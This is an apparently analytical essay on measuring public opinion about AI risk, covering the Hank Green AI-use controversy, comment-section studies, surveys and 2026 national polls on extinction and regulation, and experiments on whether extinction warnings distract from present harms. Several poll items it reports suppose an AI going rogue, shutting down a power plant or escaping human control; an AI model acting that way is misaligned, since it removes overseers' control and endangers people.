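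He then apologised at length on Reddit. Green said that relying on AI had kept him from finding his own way into a topic (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m mortified’: YouTube star Hank Green apologizes for ChatGPT overuse*). He planned to pause his personal channel and two daily word puzzles. He also wrote that his AI use had disconnected him "from where people are on this" (Pearl, 2026, *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*). He later published a policy limiting how he would use AI.

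These viewers objected to how Green worked, whereas the 2025 critics had objected to what he said and who paid him. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) attributes the anger to the brand Green and his brother John have built, which depends on being open and very human. A person could be furious about ChatGPT and still think AI might escape human control, or not mind ChatGPT and doubt that AI could escape. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how Green's audience feels about AI risk messages.

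But some of the same people may have complained both times. WNYC's *Your Personal AI Policy* describes the disappointed fans in 2026 as the AI sceptics in Green's fanbase, and AI sceptics are also the most likely to dislike a video that treats AI as immensely powerful. Green's apology and part of the earlier criticism appeared on the same Reddit forum, r/nerdfighters, where the brothers' most devoted fans gather. Two waves of complaints from that forum could have come from the same few thousand people, whereas Green's channels have roughly 32 million subscriptions.

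The complaints were still useful because they led Green to disclose something the rest of the audience didn't know, even though the viewers who complained had apparently misidentified the AI-written line. It is less clear whether most viewers minded. Green wrote that he had always believed "my audience is more likely to be right than I am", but the people he had heard from were those upset enough to write. In Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*, the science presenter Joe Hanson gives advice with the same weakness, which is to listen to the audience's reaction and base decisions about using AI on it.

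A Gartner poll cited by Axios offers the critics some support. Half of American consumers in the poll preferred brands that avoid generative AI in their messages, advertising and content, so unease about AI evidently extends beyond a few angry fans. But the poll covered companies' public-facing material, not a presenter's background research, and it did not sample Green's viewers.

Green may still have been right to apologise. His most devoted fans probably matter more to his work than an equal number of other viewers, and he had his own doubts about his habits. The episode also led many other creators to reconsider their own use of AI, according to *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026). His decision to pause makes it harder to find out what the silent audience thought, because a fall in views of his personal channel could mean that viewers lost trust in him or only that he posted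 fewer videos.

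## Large counts of comments and videos, and surveys with a comment box

The people who complained about Hank Green were a small group, but even a far larger collection of reactions, drawn from many videos, may not be reliable. Two such collections, one of about 20,000 comments and one of about 25,000 videos, gave opposite impressions of how people feel about AI.

### Counting comments and counting videos

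*Why do people hate AI* is an informal, anonymous essay based on 19,933 comments from 20 popular YouTube videos that criticise AI or warn about it. Its author sorted the comments by theme. Almost half (49%) expressed broad unease, 14% were jokes or unclear, and another 14% were about authenticity, declining skills and what it means to be human. Only 5% were about jobs and 2% about the theft of creative work. The author doesn't explain how the comments were sorted or report any check of the sorting's accuracy.

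The author then grouped the themes by emotion and got 56% uncertainty, 22% loss, 16% insult, 4% unfairness and 3% physical cost, such as water use. These figures depend heavily on the labels. The essay describes unfairness as the feeling that companies took people's work and kept the profits, but the totals only add up if comments about creative theft count as loss. It describes insult as the humiliation of seeing a machine imitate a skill that took years to learn. But the total for insult, 3,097, equals the 2,816 jokes and unclear comments plus 281 that signalled opposition to AI, so about nine in ten of the "insulted" comments seem to be ones the author couldn't interpret.

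None of the themes is extinction, though at least two of the ten most-viewed videos were about superintelligence or AI destroying humanity. Frightened comments under those videos were probably counted as "broad unease". The author concludes that the biggest pattern isn't simply "AI will kill us all", but the count can't show how many commenters feared that.

*Memes > Doom*, an analysis by the political scientist Andy Hall and colleagues, reports a more positive result. Among roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, those that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one. The videos had more than 2 billion views in total. The researchers found them by searching for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI. They then used language models to classify the transcripts, and tuned the process against samples they had checked by hand.

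Hall and colleagues weighted the topics by views. Among videos embracing AI, the largest topics were memes and visual effects (43%), careers and productivity (25%) and creative tools (15%). Among videos resisting AI, the largest were creative theft (22%), deepfakes and misinformation (19%), and job loss and general hatred of AI (13% each). Existential risk, which covers extinction, accounted for 8%.

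The three-to-one ratio also depends on how people are labeled. Hall and colleagues call the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" because they found "positive" and "negative" too crude. Someone who posts a meme of AI-generated dancing pandas counts as an adopter, but may have no opinion about AI and could even agree with the Statement on AI Risk. One reader of the article objected that using AI to make a video is different from approving of AI. If memes made up the same share of videos as of views, leaving them out would cut the ratio to about 1.7 to one.

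Another reader pointed out that the analysis covers creators but not their audiences. A video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" (low-quality, careless AI-made content) counts the same as one that viewers loved.

The two results are compatible. The anonymous author chose only critical videos and acknowledges that their comment sections "are not neutral rooms". The comments would have looked the same even if nearly every other AI video on YouTube were positive. Hall and colleagues included both critical and positive videos, but their ratio partly reflects their keywords, since a longer list of positive terms would have found more positive videos. The unit also matters, because a single panda video adds one item to the adopters' side in a count of videos but could add a thousand hostile items to a count of comments.

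Neither total measures how many people like or fear AI. The video count is more useful to a campaigner because it gives a rough idea of what people come across while scrolling. The 8% for existential risk could mean that viewers avoid the subject or that few creators make videos about it.

### Academic studies of online reactions

Academic studies describe their methods in more detail and usually check them, so they deserve more trust than an anonymous scrape, but their results still depend on the choice of material.

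Ugur and Bayram (2026), in *Psychological decoupling in responses to AI*, classified 2.3 million YouTube comments from 8,947 videos, with manual validation. Comments that mentioned signs of AI were much more negative than those that didn't. But the signs included a robotic style and a lack of authenticity, which are usually complaints already, so part of the result follows from the definitions. The study is also about reactions to content that seems machine-made, and a viewer can hate an AI voiceover without having a view on whether AI is dangerous. Few comments mentioned trust or buying anything, so the comments are a poor guide to what the negative commenters did next.

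A different choice of videos can produce a mostly positive result. In *A bridge, not a destination*, Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026) analysed 7,949 comments under ten videos about AI and mental health, and rated 58% as positive and 25% as negative. They used software that scores the emotional tone of words, so "I love my therapist, and a bot could never replace her" might well count as positive.

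Subjects that start arguments also get more weight in any count of comments. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that videos about controversial and ethical issues, such as AI art, attracted a lot of them. The effect of counting comments is easiest to see in a study of Reddit posts about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, had a language model label 798 posts. It put 246 against data centres, 96 in favour and 456 on neither side. The same data then support three quite different headlines:

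- 31% of posts opposed data centres.
- Opposing posts outnumbered favourable ones by 2.6 to 1.
- Opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as favourable ones.

The last figure is the weakest evidence about opinion. Koyama and colleagues labelled the posts but not the comments, so a reply defending data centres adds to the opposition's total if it appears under a hostile post. They also counted any post raising concerns about water or electricity as opposition, along with news reports of rejected projects. The favourable label was also unreliable. When the researchers grouped the 96 favourable posts by theme, they kept only 12, because the others had no clear theme or didn't seem favourable.

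Some researchers avoid the problem by not treating online posts as a poll. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments about AI companions, regards them as public discourse rather than public opinion. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, warn that their Reddit data do not represent wider public concern, partly because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

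Reddit worked well for Rowe and colleagues' purpose, which was to list harms from AI. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about such harms, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and built a list of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from them. The list covered the risks experts had identified and added some they had overlooked, including distinct kinds of privacy violation. It also helped the researchers spot growing concerns, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

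The same data would be a misleading measure of how common the harms are. The 575,000 posts were about a tenth of those Rowe and colleagues searched, but they had chosen the 1,000 forums where such posts were most common. In a check of 100 posts, 30% of those the model had flagged did not fit. The researchers also excluded hypothetical harms unless the writer seemed anxious or distressed, so a calm argument that AI might one day escape human control would not count.

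### The Institute for Family Studies survey

A survey with a comment box allows a more direct test, because the same people give both ratings and comments. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. The survey combined a national sample with extra respondents in six states. The institute had already campaigned against blocking state regulation of AI, so it had a stake in the answers, though Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally.

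When asked which word or phrase came closest to their view of AI's future, 36% of respondents chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Adding the first two gives the headline figure of 71% with a negative view. There was no neutral option, so someone who found AI both concerning and intriguing had to choose between them.

The comments were far more lopsided, with dozens negative and very few positive, although 29% of respondents had chosen "intriguing" or "exciting". If the people who commented had been typical, nearly three in ten comments should have been favourable. Toscano and Stone did not formally code the comments, so there is no exact figure. Even if "dozens" meant 100, that would be under 2% of respondents. So even among people who had already agreed to take a survey and only had to type in a box at the end, those who felt strongly were more likely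 to comment.

Toscano and Stone argue from the comments that the survey can't have been biased against AI companies, since several people complained that it favoured those companies. That isn't strong evidence, because someone who detests AI may find even a neutral question too kind. They also argue that many Americans hate AI with a passion that multiple-choice answers fail to capture. The comments are more useful here. One father wrote that ChatGPT had "brainwashed" his teenage daughter into hating her family. If he had only ticked "a big threat", he would have been grouped with people who were uneasy about the news.

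The ratings, by contrast, recorded mild and mixed views. Only 27% of respondents were fairly or very worried about losing their job to AI within two years, and 47% weren't worried at all. Major fines for AI companies had 70% support if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Respondents were about as willing to punish a loss of control as a present harm, but the question asked them to suppose the loss of control had happened, so it didn't measure whether they thought it would.

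The survey also tested statements about AI by five public figures. Toscano and Stone removed the names and showed the quotations in random order.

| Source of the quotation | Gist | Agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | 8% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% | 18% |
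| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America should cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created | 32% | 31% |

Removing the names was sensible, since many people would otherwise have rated the speaker rather than the statement. But the quotations differ in more than their attitude to AI. Few people would disagree that engineers should have morals, and plenty of people who love AI could accept the pope's statement. Hawley's statement is a stricter test, and 44% agreed with it, far fewer than the 71% with a negative view. None of the five quotations mentioned extinction. The test also measured only whether people agreed with the quotations, not whether the quotations changed their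 minds.

Many respondents took no side. The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, reported that 32% were neutral on the pope's statement, 38% on Hawley's and 37% on Andreessen's. This group would hardly appear in a comment section.

### Why some people rejected the Statement on AI Risk in 2023

An older pair of surveys asked every respondent for an explanation. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, Rethink Priorities, an American research nonprofit, asked 2,407 adults about the statement. It recruited them through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and reweighted their answers to match the adult population. The invitation mentioned only "a survey about current attitudes", so people couldn't have chosen the survey because they cared about AI.

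An estimated 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but about 68% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in daily life. Half put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%.

The follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, was written by David Moss and drew 1,101 new people from the same panel. Everyone had to say whether they agreed and briefly explain why. One researcher coded the reasons of the 342 who disagreed, and Moss reviewed the coding. An answer could fit several themes:

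| Reason for disagreeing | Share of objectors |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

"Science fiction" is a common jeer in comments on AI warnings, but only about ten of the 342 objectors mentioned it. Many more said that climate change, war or pandemics mattered more, which people can believe without thinking AI is harmless. Younger objectors gave this reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%).

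Many of the objections were to the statement's wording. Respondents thought it went too far to put AI on a level with nuclear war, and some of them still wanted AI monitored or carefully used. Dropping the comparison might not win these people over. Moss warns against reading their reasons too literally, because people may not know why they reacted as they did, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Someone who objects to the comparison with nuclear war may find the whole idea absurd, and would object to something else if the comparison were removed. To test whether removing it changes people's responses, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the statement with or without the comparison.

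The percentages describe objectors in an unweighted sample, so they aren't estimates for the whole public. They are also more than three years old. One respondent dismissed the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so "not yet" may be a much less common objection now.

Still, because people with mild views had to answer too, Rethink Priorities could measure what share of all respondents raised each objection, which nobody can do for comments under a video. The 36% of objectors who cited other priorities were about 11% of everyone in the follow-up. Someone who read only the 342 objections would have seen nothing but disagreement, though objectors were less than a third of the sample.

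Comments under a video may list objections as well as a survey does, and could even include the point about a physical body, which only two of the 342 objectors made. But if that comment became popular and others repeated it, the video maker could easily mistake it for the main reason people were unconvinced and spend half of the next video answering it.

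## What national polls found in 2026

National polls can estimate how many people share an opinion, which comment sections can't. Pollsters ran several on AI in September and October 2026. In September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urged the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of Americans had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The polls therefore measured opinion just after the public had heard a lot of warnings, many of them from the people building AI.

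### The autumn polls

Five polls asked about the dangers of AI or the pace of its development:

- Politico, a news organisation, had the firm Public First survey more than 2,000 adults online on 13–15 September. As Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.
- CBS News published a poll on 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.
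- Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.
- The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone on 24–28 September, with a margin of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.
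- Quinnipiac University released a poll of adults on 30 September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

The AP-NORC poll has the best documented sample, because NORC recruits its panel by random selection instead of letting people sign up. Quinnipiac also normally selects people at random. For its May survey, live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers and reached 1,316 adults, for a margin of error of 3.4 points (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Telephone and online polls both found widespread worry. That agreement is reassuring, because people who answer a call from a stranger haven't joined a panel to give opinions about technology.

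Majorities in both parties also shared the worry. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a later Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough.

It is less clear that worry was still rising. Reuters reported a "new high" of 39% in the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The margin of error on a difference between two polls of this size is about 4 points, so the increase could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed since March.

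### How many people dismiss the risk

The Quinnipiac and Politico polls suggest that only about a quarter of Americans are dismissive of AI warnings in one way or another, although people who leave hostile comments on those warnings often write as though ordinary people find the idea of extinction ridiculous. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all about a threat to human survival. In the Politico poll, 22% put the risk of AI destroying humanity at very small or nothing, and 26% thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt. These three groups may not be made up of the same people.

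Landymore describes the people who doubt the industry's sincerity as "a loud minority". The poll found that they are a minority but didn't measure how loud they are. A quarter of American adults is tens of millions of people, enough to fill the comments under any video with sincere hostility. A campaigner who reads those comments is seeing a view that many people hold, and is likely to be wrong only about how common it is.

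Some hostile comments may come from people who take the risk seriously. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have held both views. So a comment that attacks the companies, or calls their warnings self-serving, is weak evidence that its writer feels safe.

News headlines exaggerated the results. Politico's question was about likelihood, but Landymore's headline described most Americans as "terrified", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the same answers as fear. Someone can think there is a moderate chance of disaster without being afraid of it. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives a fuller breakdown. In it, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain,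 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one, 7% saw none, and the rest gave no answer. These figures match the totals in the American reports. "Moderate" is a vague word, and one person may use it for a 5% chance and another for a 40% chance.

### How wording moves the answer

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, while Politico asked how likely they thought the harm was, which probably explains part of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63%. Someone who thinks AI has a one in fifty chance of ending humanity could reasonably be very concerned, and would count as worried in the Quinnipiac poll but might tick "small" in Politico's.

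Quinnipiac also used soft wording, since "could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with. YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned, while 45% were not. Someone could quote that result accurately to argue that Americans aren't worried about extinction, but the question didn't name AI and used "will" instead of "could". Either difference might explain the lower figure, as might the date of the survey.

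The share falls further when people have to choose between concerns. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents. The other two-thirds may also have been worried about AI agents, though not more than about humans using AI to do harm.

Support for stopping AI development varies even more, depending mostly on what else is on offer. The AI Policy Institute, an American research group, asked about a temporary ban on more powerful systems in June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The table compares its results with Politico's and Quinnipiac's:

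| Poll | Support for a halt | Main alternative | Support for the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Politico, September | 48% | Keep building for the benefits | 31% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 30% | Slow down (one of four options) | 47% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 21% | Mandatory guardrails | 66% |

Some of the variation comes from differences in dates, samples and descriptions of the halt. But the first and last rows come from the same people, who read almost identical descriptions of the ban a moment apart. The ban lost two-thirds of its support when they could choose guardrails instead. Most of the ban's supporters apparently wanted some action on AI, and chose a ban when the only alternative was doing nothing. The CBS and Quinnipiac results fit this explanation, because people who can choose to slow down mostly prefer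 that to stopping.

Campaign groups can find a poll to suit almost any policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter asking for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. The same survey found that almost three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Both results are probably accurate, but quoting only the first makes the public seem keener on a pause than on regulation.

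Costs matter as well. Three of the autumn polls asked people to weigh safety against America's position in AI:

- Quinnipiac asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of innovation was more important, and safety won by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).
- Reuters/Ipsos set safe and responsible development against keeping a lead over other countries, and safety won by 73% to 23%.
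- Politico asked whether it was acceptable for the United States to *fall behind* other countries to make AI safer. 43% thought so, while 37% would accept the risk to stay ahead.

Safety led by a wide margin in the first two polls, which mentioned no specific downside to choosing it, but only narrowly in Politico's, which did. Opponents of regulation usually bring up China, so support in a real political fight would probably be closer to Politico's figure.

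Support for safeguards holds up better than support for a halt when the wording changes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% agreed to standards even if they slowed development. In Rutgers' summer 2026 survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, people had to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. A clear majority still chose strict regulation, by 59% to 25%.

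### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

The AI Policy Institute tested more versions of the regulation question than any other pollster covered here. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. That margin accounts for chance variation but not for differences between people who join panels and other voters.

The institute has its own position on the issue. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a write-up of an earlier survey, quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network as saying the results show "why we need AI legislation now". The institute published every question in full in June, so readers can check whether its position affected the wording.

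The wording of some poll questions may have increased support for regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of one of them contains no counterargument. In that question, mandatory guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. It described the guardrails as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. It described no regulation as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and didn't mention faster innovation or any other reason to choose it, so the 70-point lead isn't very surprising.

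Eight other questions gave the case for and against a policy. One, about safety tests before release, included the objection that testing would slow innovation and give the government too much control. It had 71% support and 13% opposition. Across the eight, support ranged from 55%, for working with other countries on shared standards, to 71%, and opposition never exceeded 26%. These are more believable estimates of how voters would react after hearing both sides, though a one-sentence objection is much weaker than a well-funded advertising campaign.

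The highest percentages came from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. Eighty-six percent agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI, and 84% agreed with a statement that more powerful AI brings "a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it.

The item describes the risk as serious and combines two claims, so a respondent who doubts the danger but sees no harm in Congress looking into it has to give one answer to both. People also tend to agree with a statement more often than they would choose the same view from a list. The 84% is therefore a poor estimate of how many voters believe humans could lose control of AI, although it suggests that few would object to a politician who said so.

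### Agreement and salience

All of these questions raise AI themselves, so none of them measures salience, or how AI ranks against issues like prices and health care.

The difference between accepting a warning about AI and worrying about AI in daily life was clearest in Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls. In April, 72% of American adults said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. The figure was much the same in June, even though most respondents to that poll agreed with the Statement on AI Risk.

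Most of the newer results that seem to show AI becoming more salient measure something slightly different. In the Rutgers survey, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI. That isn't comparable with the 2023 figures, because a person can be worried when asked and still rarely think about it. A 2026 Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3 points, found that voters saw AI regulation as urgent, but people can see many issues as urgent at once. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, a forecast someone could make while planning to vote entirely on the cost of living.

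The AP-NORC poll comes closest to a ranking, though only of goals within AI policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People could rate every goal as very important, so the poll doesn't show which of the top two they would put first. One truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. Gallup found in 2026 that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years.

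In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. If voters see no difference between the parties on AI, the issue won't affect their choice, however strongly they feel about it. For an organisation that wants new laws, this may be a bigger obstacle than the quarter of the public who dismiss the risk.

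### Did concern about losing control collapse?

One claim is that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which seems to contradict the autumn polls. If that is right, extinction messages would look like a failure, since concern would have almost halved while campaigners were spending more to raise it.

The claim that concern almost halved comes from a report by the Seismic Foundation, which has some stake in the matter because it recommends talking about present harms. But the foundation has also said that concern held near 60%. If both statements are accurate, they must refer to different questions or different groups of people.

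A comparison over time needs the same question and the same kind of sample in both years. Otherwise, wording alone could easily produce a drop of 31 points. Two questions in a single Quinnipiac survey produced a larger gap, with 73% concerned about AI threatening human survival but only 33% choosing autonomous agents as a greater concern than human misuse. If one pollster had published the 73% in 2024 and another the 33% in 2026, someone would probably have reported a sharp fall in concern.

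Other pollsters mostly report the opposite trend, though none of their trends is specifically about loss of control. In a Fox News poll in late 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. CBS found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, which is closer to loss of control and hard to reconcile with a true level of 36%.

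Concern about losing control may have fallen for a while and recovered with the news of September 2026, or it may have fallen relative to other worries. Making either case would require the exact wording of both questions. Without that wording, the fall from 67% to 36% isn't good evidence that extinction messages have stopped working.

### Why high concern does not show that a message works

The 73% also can't be credited to any particular message. Quinnipiac didn't show its respondents a video or ask what they had watched. Their concern could come from ControlAI's campaigns, though most of them have probably never heard of the group. It could also come from the researcher who left Anthropic, from films, or from using a chatbot that made things up.

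High concern can make it harder for a message to have an effect. If three-quarters of an audience is already concerned, a video that aims only to make people concerned can persuade just the remaining quarter, who are likely to be the hardest to persuade. It could still move some of the 35% who were "somewhat" concerned to "very" concerned.

People who are worried about AI can still dislike a video that warns about it. They may distrust the sponsor, find the presenter smug, think the argument is weak even if they agree with its conclusion, or feel that the video asks too little or too much of them.

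A national average may also be the wrong baseline for a video's audience. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 41% of those under 35 were. A science channel on YouTube probably has a younger audience than the electorate, so its viewers may well start out less worried than voters overall. They may also be harder to persuade on policy, as only 50% of the under-35s preferred mandatory government review of advanced AI to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

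## Whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms

The critics of Hank Green's video wanted it to include more about present harms. Some researchers go further and argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from those harms. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told a newspaper in 2024 that focusing entirely on extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the interview and calls this view the Distraction Argument.

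The argument that extinction warnings distract people from present harms can hold even if extinction is possible. People can follow only a few issues at once, newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. A machine that kills everyone makes a better story than software that unfairly rejects a mortgage application, so it may get more attention than its probability deserves, while the rejected applicant gets no help. AI companies may also prefer a debate about future systems to one about the products they sell today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that made a similar case and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

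Whether any of this happens is a factual question, and the answer could differ for people's worries, newspaper space, charitable funding and lawmakers' time. The best evidence is about people's worries.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, recruited everyone through Prolific, the opt-in panel that Rethink Priorities used, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. They ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

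Each experiment had four groups:

- One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence.
- Another read five about dangers AI poses now, such as discrimination and misinformation.
- Another read five about AI's benefits.
- The control group read no headlines.

The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times. Otherwise, a difference between groups might have reflected one newspaper's writing more than the subject of the headlines.

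Participants then rated extinction risks, present harms and benefits. The *capability* question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi worried that this wording mixed up different ideas, so they added two questions. The *likelihood* question asked how likely an outcome was within ten years, and the *impact* question asked how significant it would be if it occurred.

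The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of getting a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for running many tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without it, we would expect three or four of them to pass the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

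| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Extinction risks: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Extinction risks: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
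| Present harms: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Ratings for six of the seven present harms also rose, although only one of those rises was clearly more than chance. If extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

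The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms. We would expect this fall if the objection were right, since job losses might seem less significant to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. It didn't recur in the third experiment, where the published figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. Half of the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so nobody has rechecked the British result. A small distraction effect on perceived impact is possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

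Participants also rated present harms above extinction risks on capability and likelihood, even after reading the extinction headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes people as "much more worried" about present risks. That seems a bit strong, because people rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. Bias already happens, so anyone should rate it as more likely than extinction, but rating it as more likely isn't the same as worrying about it more. The ratings do show that the headlines didn't leave people thinking of AI mainly as a future problem.

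### Adding a warning or replacing one

Participants who read extinction headlines in these experiments saw five more items about AI than the control group did, so the headlines didn't replace any other stories. Mitchell's objection is mostly about cases where they do, as when an editor with room for one story about AI picks extinction over bias. Researchers could test that by showing everyone the same number of stories and, for half of the participants, replacing some of the present-harm stories with extinction stories.

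The ratings don't measure salience either, because the questions themselves bring up present harms. By 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction warnings. If that news had already distracted people, five more headlines might not have made much difference.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) studied distraction on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* used surveys, tweets and news coverage from the United States, Italy and China to compare the idea that people have a limited amount of worry with the idea that they have a limited amount of attention. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. This fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about concern, and it suggests that the attention version of the objection deserves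 to be taken more seriously. The comparison is imperfect because COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, while a story about AI ending humanity may lead people to read about AI in general, including its present harms.

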